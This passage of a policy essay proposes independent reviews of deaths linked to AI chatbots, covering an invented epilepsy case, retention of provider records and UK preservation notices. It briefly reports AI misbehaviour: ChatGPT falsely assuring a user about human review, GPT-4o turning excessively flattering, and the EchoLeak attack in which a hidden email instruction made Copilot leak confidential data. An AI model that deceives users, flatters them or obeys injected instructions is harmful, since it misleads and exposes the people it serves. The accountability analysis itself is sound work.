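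The panel should talk to relatives early, with an advocate whom the investigator pays for. Relatives may have noticed when the person stopped sleeping or began quoting a chatbot. They should be able to propose questions, read the draft and have their disagreements printed in the report. But they should not control the findings, because some will be suing the provider and others may have missed chances to prevent the harm themselves, like the Southport attacker's parents. After a killing, the victims' families and the killer's family may also want different things from the review.

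The published report should contain the merged timeline, the findings with the evidence for each, and the recommendations. It should leave out methods of harm, workable ways to get round a safeguard, the names of junior staff and most of the transcript. A dead person's chats may be the most private record they ever made, and a panel can usually summarise the few passages that matter. The provider should have 56 days to reply, the same time that recipients of English coroners' reports get. A year later, the investigator should publish what changed.

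The law should bar litigants from using the panel's opinions to establish liability, but let them use the underlying facts. American courts already apply a similar rule in suits for damages, where litigants may use the NTSB's factual records but not its conclusions about cause. A grieving family could then rely on an internal email that the panel uncovered, but would have to prove for itself that the company was negligent. The panel shouldn't avoid facts just because they look bad for someone. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, inspectors may make findings from which readers could infer blame, as long as they express no opinion on it.

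### An invented case, from notification to finding

This case is invented. A 26-year-old man with epilepsy had taken tablets every day for six years without a seizure. On 10 March he told a chatbot that the tablets made him tired and asked whether he still needed them. It replied that he had probably outgrown his epilepsy. He stopped taking the tablets, and on 21 April he died after a seizure.

His sister found the conversation on his laptop and told the coroner, who notified the investigator on 5 May. The provider had not known about the death. The investigator opened a full review because only the provider's records could show what its staff knew about replies like this one. The timeline below sets out what people other than the man knew.

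| Date | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Provider's testers | In 40% of long test conversations, the chatbot supported users who wanted to stop a prescribed medicine | Told managers |
| 20 February | Provider's managers | The test result, and that engineers had a working fix | Held the fix for the next model, due on 1 May |
| 2 April | Doctor's surgery | An automatic alert that he had not collected his tablets | Did not call him |
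| 14 April | His sister | He had stopped taking the tablets | Urged him to see his doctor |

About 3,000 users a month asked the chatbot about stopping a medicine. If their conversations went like the tests, it was giving about 1,200 of them bad advice every month. Serious harm to someone was predictable, even though nobody at the company could have predicted that this man would die. The risk was high enough to call for action.

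The panel then asked outsiders who did not know that anyone had died to judge the decisions. Six former release managers read the February test result mixed in with nine others, and five said they would have released the fix within days. Ten family doctors read a week of the surgery's alerts, and four said they would have called this patient. The provider had therefore departed from accepted practice, but doctors disagreed about what the surgery should have done.

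For an earlier fix to save him, three things had to go right.

1. The fix had to change the reply. In 200 reruns of his conversation, the original system encouraged him to stop 130 times (65%). The fixed system did so in 10 of 200 (5%). He did get a bad reply, so the chance that the fix would have replaced it with a good one is 60 in 65, or 92%, if the fix never makes a good reply worse.
2. He had to keep taking the tablets. The old system had answered similar questions differently from one user to the next, partly by chance. Among users who mentioned their medicine again later, 70% of those it had encouraged to stop had stopped, compared with 30% of those it had told to ask a doctor. So of every 70 who stopped after encouragement, about 40 would have carried on after a caution, which is 57%. These users may not be typical, and the panel's own estimates for this man ran from 40% to 70%, with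 a median of 55%.
3. The tablets had to work. A neurologist advised that they would have cut his risk of a fatal seizure in those six weeks by 90%.

Multiplying the three gives 46% (0.92 × 0.55 × 0.9), with a range from 33% to 58%.

For the surgery, the panel found that staff usually reach 60% of patients within a week. It thought there was a 65% chance that a call would have persuaded him to start again, with estimates from 50% to 80%. Combined with the same 90% for the tablets, these figures give a 35% chance that trying to call him would have saved him.

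| Decision | Missed opportunity? | How sure is the panel? | Chance that acting would have averted the death | How sure is the panel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider held back the fix | Yes | Very sure: dated documents, and five of six outsiders would have acted | 46% (33–58%) | Fairly unsure: depends on how he would have taken advice |
| Surgery did not call | Possibly | Unsure: four of ten doctors would have called | 35% (27–43%) | Unsure: little evidence of how he would have responded |
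| Sister did not do more | No, she urged him to get help | Very sure | Not estimated | Not applicable |

The panel had to grade its confidence separately from the probability. More reruns would hardly change the 46%, but a message in which he promised his sister never to skip a tablet again might change it a lot.

Either action alone would probably not have saved him, but the two together might have. If a man who had ignored the chatbot's caution would also have been harder for the surgery to persuade, so that its call had only a 20% chance of working, the combined chance is about 55%. With estimates this rough, that is too close to even for a firm verdict. The panel could tell his sister that the company missed a clear opportunity, that taking it would have given her brother a roughly even chance, and that nobody can honestly give a more exact figure.

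It could also recommend that the provider release fixes for dangerous medical advice as soon as they work, without waiting for a new model. Six months later, the investigator could repeat the February test to see whether the 40% had fallen.

### Cost, self-incrimination, trade secrets and over-reporting

An AI review would need engineers and computing time, so it would probably cost much more than an ordinary homicide investigation. If each review cost £150,000 (an invented figure) and the investigator ran 20 a year, the total would be £3 million, plus the cost of permanent staff. Providers could fund the reviews through a levy set by law, so that no company would pay for its own investigation or could threaten to stop paying.

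A more serious doubt is whether the money would save lives, since researchers have found little evidence that existing reviews reduce deaths. Reviews of AI systems have the advantage that one fix can reach every user of a model, whereas a hospital's new policy reaches only its own patients. Investigators can also measure within days whether a harmful reply has become rarer, though that would not show that fewer people die. A government could reasonably start with a trial of a few years and publish the results.

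Self-incrimination is mainly a problem for individuals. Under American law, companies have no right to withhold documents just because they are incriminating, but an engineer who approved a dangerous release may well refuse to talk. The law could require her to answer and bar prosecutors from using her answers against her unless she lied. Prosecutors could still use emails and other evidence they obtained independently. This protection might occasionally make a prosecution harder. Where the police suspect a serious crime, the investigator should first agree with them on the order of interviews.

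The same worry affects companies' willingness to report. Hoefer observes that a candid report, which may record what engineers knew and when, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps but does not stop a claimant from using the facts in the report. Some companies will still say as little as they can, so the investigator needs the power to compel disclosure as well as to promise protection.

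Trade secrets are easier to deal with. A panel seldom needs a copy of the model's weights, because the provider can rerun the system on its own computers under supervision. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, anyone who discloses an inspector's information without authority can go to prison for up to two years, and an AI investigator's staff should face the same penalty for unauthorised disclosure. Because companies may be tempted to call every embarrassing document a secret, the chair should decide what counts as one, and the report should describe in general terms whatever it leaves out.

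Defensive over-reporting is harder to prevent. A provider that expects criticism for every missed warning may start sending the police thousands of weak ones, which would harm innocent users in the same way as a low referral threshold. It could also send the investigator too many trivial incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty to report would mean more work for companies and authorities, especially if people have to read each report. Providers could report minor incidents monthly as structured data and file individual reports only for deaths and serious injuries.

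To discourage needless calls to the police, panels should also examine mistaken referrals. If a provider sent officers to the homes of 500 harmless users in the same month that it missed a dangerous one, the panel should report this and estimate how a threshold low enough to catch the dangerous user would have affected everyone else.

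## Which records AI providers would need to keep

A preservation notice can save only the records a provider still has when the notice arrives. No later order can recover a conversation the company has already deleted, or the reasons staff decided against calling the police if they never wrote them down. A law on reviews would therefore have to specify in advance which records providers must keep and for how long.

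### From a review's questions to a list of records

The choice of records should start from what a panel has to find out. To establish a missed opportunity to prevent harm, the panel must show what people at the provider knew, what they could have done and what the provider's own rules required. To judge predictability, it needs to know how many similar warnings were not followed by harm. To judge preventability, it may need to rerun the system with one safeguard changed.

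| Record | Question it answers | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and agent actions, with the web pages, files and tool results the system received | What did the user reveal, and what did the system reply or do? | At least 90 days, even if the user deletes them; 2 years for flagged accounts |
| Detector scores and flags | What did the provider's systems pick up, and when? | 2 years for flagged accounts; 10 years for weekly totals at each score |
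| Staff decisions with reasons, including decisions to do nothing | Who knew, what did they decide and why? | 5 years |
| Warnings and offers of help shown to the user | Did the user see them, and what happened next? | Same as the conversation |
| Links between accounts | Did a banned user come back? Did the person have other accounts? | 5 years from a ban; otherwise same as the conversation |
| Test results and complaints | Did managers know about the fault before the harm? | 10 years |
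| The policy in force on each date, with reasons for changes | What did the provider's own practice call for? | 10 years |
| Model version, hidden instructions, filters and settings, plus what the system remembered about the user | Would a different safeguard have changed the reply? | 5 years after the model leaves service; memory same as the conversation |
| Protected sample of ordinary accounts | Was the failing more common where harm occurred? | 2 years, then a fresh sample |

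The suggested retention periods are based on how long cases take to develop and come to light. In the invented case of the man with epilepsy, the chatbot gave its bad advice on 10 March and the investigator heard of his death on 5 May, 56 days later. A provider that deleted conversations after 30 days would have deleted that one on 9 April, before he died. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account about eight months before the shootings. In the Southport case, the school attack that should have alerted every agency happened more than four and a half years before the murders.

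Most of the argument about privacy concerns the conversations. A dated copy of a referral threshold contains no information about users, and a test report can be written without any. Providers could keep both for a decade with almost no effect on anyone's privacy. A panel also needs both records to tell whether a reviewer ignored a good rule or correctly followed a bad one.

Staff should record a decision when they make it and attach a copy of what they had read. The entry should name who recommended what and who decided. A dated entry like this could largely settle the dispute over who at OpenAI decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

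Companies have a reason to write less, because a claimant's lawyers may later read their records. If the law required them to record their reasons, failing to do so would itself be a breach. A reviewer who handles hundreds of accounts in a shift can't write a long explanation for each, but could tick a box on a short form to show which part of the threshold the case failed to meet.

Providers would need to keep a dated log of warnings so that a panel can find the relevant parts of a conversation. Totals, such as OpenAI's counts of how often ChatGPT recommended help, don't show where to look. A log of flags would also let a panel check what a chatbot told a user about human review, such as ChatGPT's false assurance to Allan Brooks.

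Investigators can answer some questions about other users without reading anyone's messages. For example, they can use weekly totals at each score to find how many accounts scored above 60 out of 100 for danger. They need the protected sample for questions they cannot answer from totals, such as how often the chatbot encouraged users who came to no harm. If 1% of users received a certain kind of reply, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would usually give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of that figure. The provider should remove names from the sample and let only the investigator open it, since a long conversation can identify someone even without a name.

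### Finding out why a system behaved as it did

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out in more detail which technical records an investigator needs. The paper is about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, but much of its scheme also applies to chatbots. It draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's habits to one person's mistake.

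| Type of cause | Examples | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Bad training data, unclear hidden instructions, faults in the code around the model | Hidden instructions, logs from that code, technical documents, lists of changes |
| Contextual factors | A vague request, a broken tool, a web page with malicious text | The user's prompts, outside information the agent received, details of its tools |
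| Cognitive errors | Overlooking a message, misreading the task, choosing a bad plan, carrying out a step wrongly | The model's written reasoning, its replies and its actions |

The written reasoning, replies and actions help with all three types, as do time stamps and the exact version and settings. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" as a label for visible mistakes and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. An investigator should treat that reasoning as a clue and test it by rerunning the system.

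One incident can involve all three types. A flaw called EchoLeak let an attacker make the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. The public notices described what could happen, but outsiders could not tell whether the assistant failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the prompts that passed between the assistant's parts, its reasoning and the documents on its defences to find out.

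Developers would need to store, by default, all inputs and outputs of the model and the other parts of the system. They would keep these logs for a limited initial period, extend it if an investigation needed more time, and keep logs longer where the stakes are higher, such as when an agent can spend a user's money or reads about weapons. For each tool, they would record what the agent tried to do, what it got back, how it obtained access, and the state of things before and after, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

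Developers would also keep a list of changes for every new version. OpenAI needed such a list in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem together. In May 2025, a small edit to the hidden instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations. An investigator could not have identified that cause from the model's name alone.

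Providers would also need to keep old models usable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. To rerun a case, investigators would also need the filters and surrounding code, which are harder to preserve than the weights.

The scheme explains an agent's behaviour better than a company's. It covers the output of the classifiers that screen messages, but not whether an employee read that output or what a manager decided. In the invented case of the false police tip, complete technical logs would show how the model found the form and whether its instructions forbade using it. Only earlier test reports and the managers' notes would show whether the company had good reason to expect the false tip.

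### What providers keep now

Ezell and colleagues reported that in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Later that year, it began keeping consumers' chats for up to five years if they let it train models on them. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a ChatGPT conversation stayed in the user's account until the user deleted it. OpenAI then erased it within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it. Google deleted conversations with its Gemini chatbot after 18 months by default, but kept them for up to three years if human reviewers had read them.

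Companies chose these periods for purposes such as training, security and legal compliance, and they suit death reviews poorly. Under Anthropic's later policy, a user who let the company train on their chats could leave five years of evidence, far more than a user of the same model who refused. These policies also cover only users' data, so they don't commit companies to keeping reviewers' notes or old referral thresholds.

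Providers have almost no records of some uses. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved business customers agreements under which they store no conversations unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that this can make a full investigation impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some kinds of misuse. When someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer, its developer has no logs, so investigators depend on what they can recover from the device.

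The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which would not normally include a general chatbot. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers, and the organisations that use the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years. These duties have been postponed along with other high-risk rules. Six months is also too short for a case like Tumbler Ridge, because a provider that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted those from June 2025 before the attack.

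Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models, companies should keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. That is long enough for most reviews, but it helps only once the company has noticed the incident.

Even when the logs survive, families may struggle to get them. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her and that the company declined to hand over his full conversations. The dispute is hard to resolve fairly because the victim's family has a strong reason to read the killer's chats but no claim to his account. An independent investigator could read them without giving either family control of them.

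### The records TikTok no longer had

A British case about social media shows how evidence disappears. Julian Sweeney, known as Jools, died in Gloucestershire in April 2022, aged 14. His inquest that September lasted less than 30 minutes and left his death largely unexplained. His mother, Ellen Roome, sold her business to investigate, and in July 2026 the High Court quashed the inquest's findings and ordered a new inquest. *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* (Warby and Williams, 2026) sets out what investigators missed.

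The detective in charge had no training in digital forensics and searched the boy's phone by hand. She asked TikTok for his data, but it refused without a court order, which she could not get because she was not investigating an indictable offence, the more serious kind of crime. The coroner never contacted TikTok. According to the company's solicitor, TikTok deleted some data on his behaviour under its normal retention policy before it was told he had died. It still had his login records, lists of videos he had liked, and any of those videos still on the platform.

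The judgment does not give the date of the deletion or specify whether the detective's request mentioned the death. Either way, a provider that refuses an official request should have to preserve the data while the investigator looks for another legal way to obtain it. American law already gives American authorities a similar power. They can require a provider to preserve the records it holds for 90 days while they seek a court order, and they can renew the request for another 90 days.

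An order to preserve a person's account can miss much of the evidence unless the provider also has to search for other accounts that share a phone number, device or payment card. The police knew of only one TikTok account belonging to Roome's son. Roome identified two more that she believed were his and told TikTok in April 2024, two years after his death. The Tumbler Ridge attacker also had a second account.

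The data that Roome obtained showed about 30 logins a day, and some of the links her son had opened no longer worked. She understood that TikTok had probably removed the videos because they were inappropriate, but she could not confirm that from the dead links. Investigators would face the same problem when an AI agent has read a web page that later changed. The provider therefore needs to keep a copy of what the agent received as well as the page's address.

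The judgment has limited force as a precedent. UK Inquest Law Blog's *The modern Inquest* (2026) notes that nobody opposed the application. Doughty Street Chambers (2026) adds that some of the court's reasons, such as witnesses the police had not interviewed, had nothing to do with social media and might have been enough on their own. The court did not decide whether TikTok played any part in the death. Roome alleges in a separate Delaware lawsuit that the app's design played a part, and the TikTok companies have asked that court to dismiss her claim.

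### Preservation notices in Britain

British coroners now have a tool that did not exist when Jools died. Ofcom's *Data Preservation Notices* (2025) explains that since 30 September 2025 the regulator, which oversees online safety, has had a duty to issue a preservation notice when a coroner gives it certain information about a child's death. The Chief Coroner describes the process in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Obtaining Information Regarding the Use of Online Services*:

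1. The coroner writes to Ofcom with the child's name and date of birth, any known email addresses and a list of services that may be relevant. Usernames and phone numbers are optional but make the accounts easier to find.
2. Ofcom sends each service a notice. It usually issues demands for information in draft first, but Ofcom's *Section 100 and 101 Online Safety Act* (2025) explains that it skips this step for preservation notices to improve the chances of saving the data.
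3. The provider looks for the child's accounts and takes reasonable steps, without delay, to stop any deletion. If it finds nothing, it tells Ofcom, which informs the coroner.
4. The provider keeps the data for a year. The coroner can have this extended by up to six months at a time, as often as necessary.
5. To read the data, the coroner makes a separate request, either to the provider or through Ofcom.

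The best feature of this design is that it separates freezing data from accessing it. Nobody sees the child's messages when they are frozen, so a coroner can ask for a freeze on thin evidence and decide later whether the data matters. The Chief Coroner advises coroners to ask the family about the child's internet use whenever its relevance "cannot be ruled out", and says relatives need not be certain of the details. The process still fails if the child had accounts that nobody knew about, or if the child or the provider had already deleted the material.

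The process depends on a busy coroner thinking to ask, which is a weakness. Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, known as Jools' Law, would make it close to automatic. A senior coroner would have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning that the body of a child aged 5 to 17 was in their area, and this would trigger the notices. The exceptions are deaths that the coroner has no duty to investigate and deaths to which the child's internet use is of "no relevance".

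The main duties had not started by late July 2026. The only part in force was a technical provision, which took effect on 29 June, on how regulations may describe the services that receive notices. Under the older process, coroners must request each notice and name the services themselves.

Jools' Law also cuts the initial period for coroners' notices in England and Wales from a year to six months. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the House of Lords debate on this change. Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned with bereaved parents, said that 45% of inquests take longer than six months and 18% more than a year, and feared that someone would forget to extend a notice. The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the six months were for deciding whether the data mattered, not for finishing the inquest, and that a coroner could extend the period simply by deciding to. She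 thought a shorter period was needed to keep the scheme proportionate, because automatic notices would preserve far more messages from the child's friends and other living people.

Levitt's point about third parties is a good reason for an early decision, but not for deleting the data if nobody decides. If a coroner's office overlooks the date, the provider may permanently delete the evidence. If the data instead stayed frozen until the coroner released it, the same oversight would leave some messages stored, unread, for longer than necessary. That is a much smaller harm, and Ofcom could limit it by sending a reminder.

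Kidron also thought the "no relevance" exception was too broad, because coroners may not realise what a child did online. During the debate, Levitt said the exception covered activity that was "clearly irrelevant". Kidron said that phrase would have been perfect for the law, but the Act kept the original wording.

### Whether the British notices cover chatbots

The notices apply to services that Ofcom regulates under the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly with social media and search engines in mind. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. A simple companion app may meet all three conditions, even though a lonely teenager may share more with it than on any social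 network.

ChatGPT can search the web, so the Act probably covers at least that function. But a provider might argue that a conversation in which the chatbot did not search the web is not part of the regulated service. Ofcom or a court would have to settle this, and a coroner should request the notice anyway.

Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* describes a new power, section 216A, that lets a minister extend the Act to more AI services to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit serious listed offences. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England, so the extended rules could deal with some of the worst replies, but the advice in the invented epilepsy case would probably break no criminal law. Chatbots added this way would be subject to preservation notices only if the new regulations provided for it.

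A notice designed for social media would also leave out much of what a panel needs. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on Guidance for Data Preservation Notices* lists the data covered by Ofcom's draft guidance as content, metadata, search requests, friend lists and the channels a child followed. For a chatbot, the list should include the model version, the hidden instructions, what the system stored about the child, and any flags on the account. Test results and staff policies are not about the child, so providers need a separate duty to keep them.

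The scheme is limited to children who have died. It would not cover an adult's suicide, and if an adult killed a child, a notice about the child would not normally preserve the killer's conversations. Police can seek those during a criminal investigation, but may not make it a priority if the killer is dead and cannot be prosecuted. An AI investigator would need the power to make providers keep the records of anyone whose use of the system may have contributed to the harm, whatever their age and whether they were the victim or the attacker.

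American law is a further obstacle. Kidron told the Lords that Ofcom's powers might conflict with the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts what American companies may disclose. A minister had written to her that the Act's interpretation was "not settled" and that officials, Ofcom and providers were discussing how to proceed. A British notice could therefore preserve a conversation that the coroner can never read. Few coroners have tested this. By 18 November 2025, Ofcom had issued only seven draft notices to obtain data from services on a coroner's behalf.

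### Keeping everything, keeping flagged cases or freezing on notice

The simplest rule would be to keep every conversation for years, because nobody can know in advance which ones a panel will need. Complete records would also supply comparison cases. However, they would include what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and about friends who never agreed to be discussed. European data protection law protects those friends, although it does not cover users who have died. The stored conversations would also attract hackers, and some users would stop asking for help if they knew they could never delete the request.

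People may also ask courts for access to records kept under a safety law for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete, because newspapers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order stopped applying to new conversations in September, after OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

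Keeping records only for flagged accounts protects most users' privacy, but it loses the cases the detector missed. A panel could then examine how staff responded to warnings, but not why the system failed to flag other cases. The provider's record would also look better than it was, since every remaining case would be one its detector had caught. A provider could also reduce the evidence against itself by flagging fewer people.

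Freezing data on notice affects the fewest users, but it depends on the notice arriving quickly. Suppose a provider deletes each conversation after 30 days and a notice arrives ten days after a death. The provider can then preserve only the conversations from the last 20 days of the person's life. If the conversations went on for months, the panel would not see how they began, which would make it even more likely to focus on the last event.

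The rules can also be combined. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million users, and 100 of them die in a year in circumstances that call for a review. Its detector flags 100,000 accounts, including 40 of those 100. The provider receives a notice within 30 days of the most important conversation in 50% of cases, within 90 days in 80%, and within two years in all of them. These percentages are the same for flagged and unflagged accounts.

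| Rule (invented figures) | Cases in which the key conversation survives | Whose conversations the provider keeps beyond 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep flagged accounts for 2 years | 40 | 100,000 users |
| Delete after 30 days unless a notice arrives | 50 | Up to 100 users |
| Both of these rules | 70 | About 100,000 users |
| Both, but with deletion after 90 days | 88 | All 10 million for 60 more days, and 100,000 for 2 years |
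| Keep everything for 2 years | 100 | All 10 million users for 2 years |

With both rules, the provider has records of the 40 flagged cases and half of the other 60. Deleting records after 90 days instead of 30 preserves those for another 18 cases. Keeping everything for two years would add only 12 more, and would require holding 10 million people's conversations for an extra 21 months.

The 90-day version seems the best compromise on these figures, though real figures could change that. If notices usually arrived within a month, the extra 60 days would help in few cases. If families typically took a year to find out about a chatbot, 90 days would usually be too short. A government could start with 90 days, have investigators record how often a notice came too late, and adjust the period after two years.

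Providers can reduce the loss of privacy during those 90 days. When a user deletes a conversation, the company could move it to a sealed store that its staff may not use for training, advertising or product design. Only a valid notice would allow anyone to open it before the 90 days ran out, and the law would have to bar access for other lawsuits. Users should see the rule in plain words before they start typing, because a "delete" button that takes 90 days to erase a conversation would otherwise mislead them.

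Relatives should be able to ask for a freeze too. A parent who finds a disturbing conversation may not know that an investigator exists, and the coroner may take weeks to decide whether to investigate. If a relative provided proof of the death, the provider could freeze the account for 60 days without showing them any of its contents. If no investigator asked for the data in that time, the normal deletion date would apply again.
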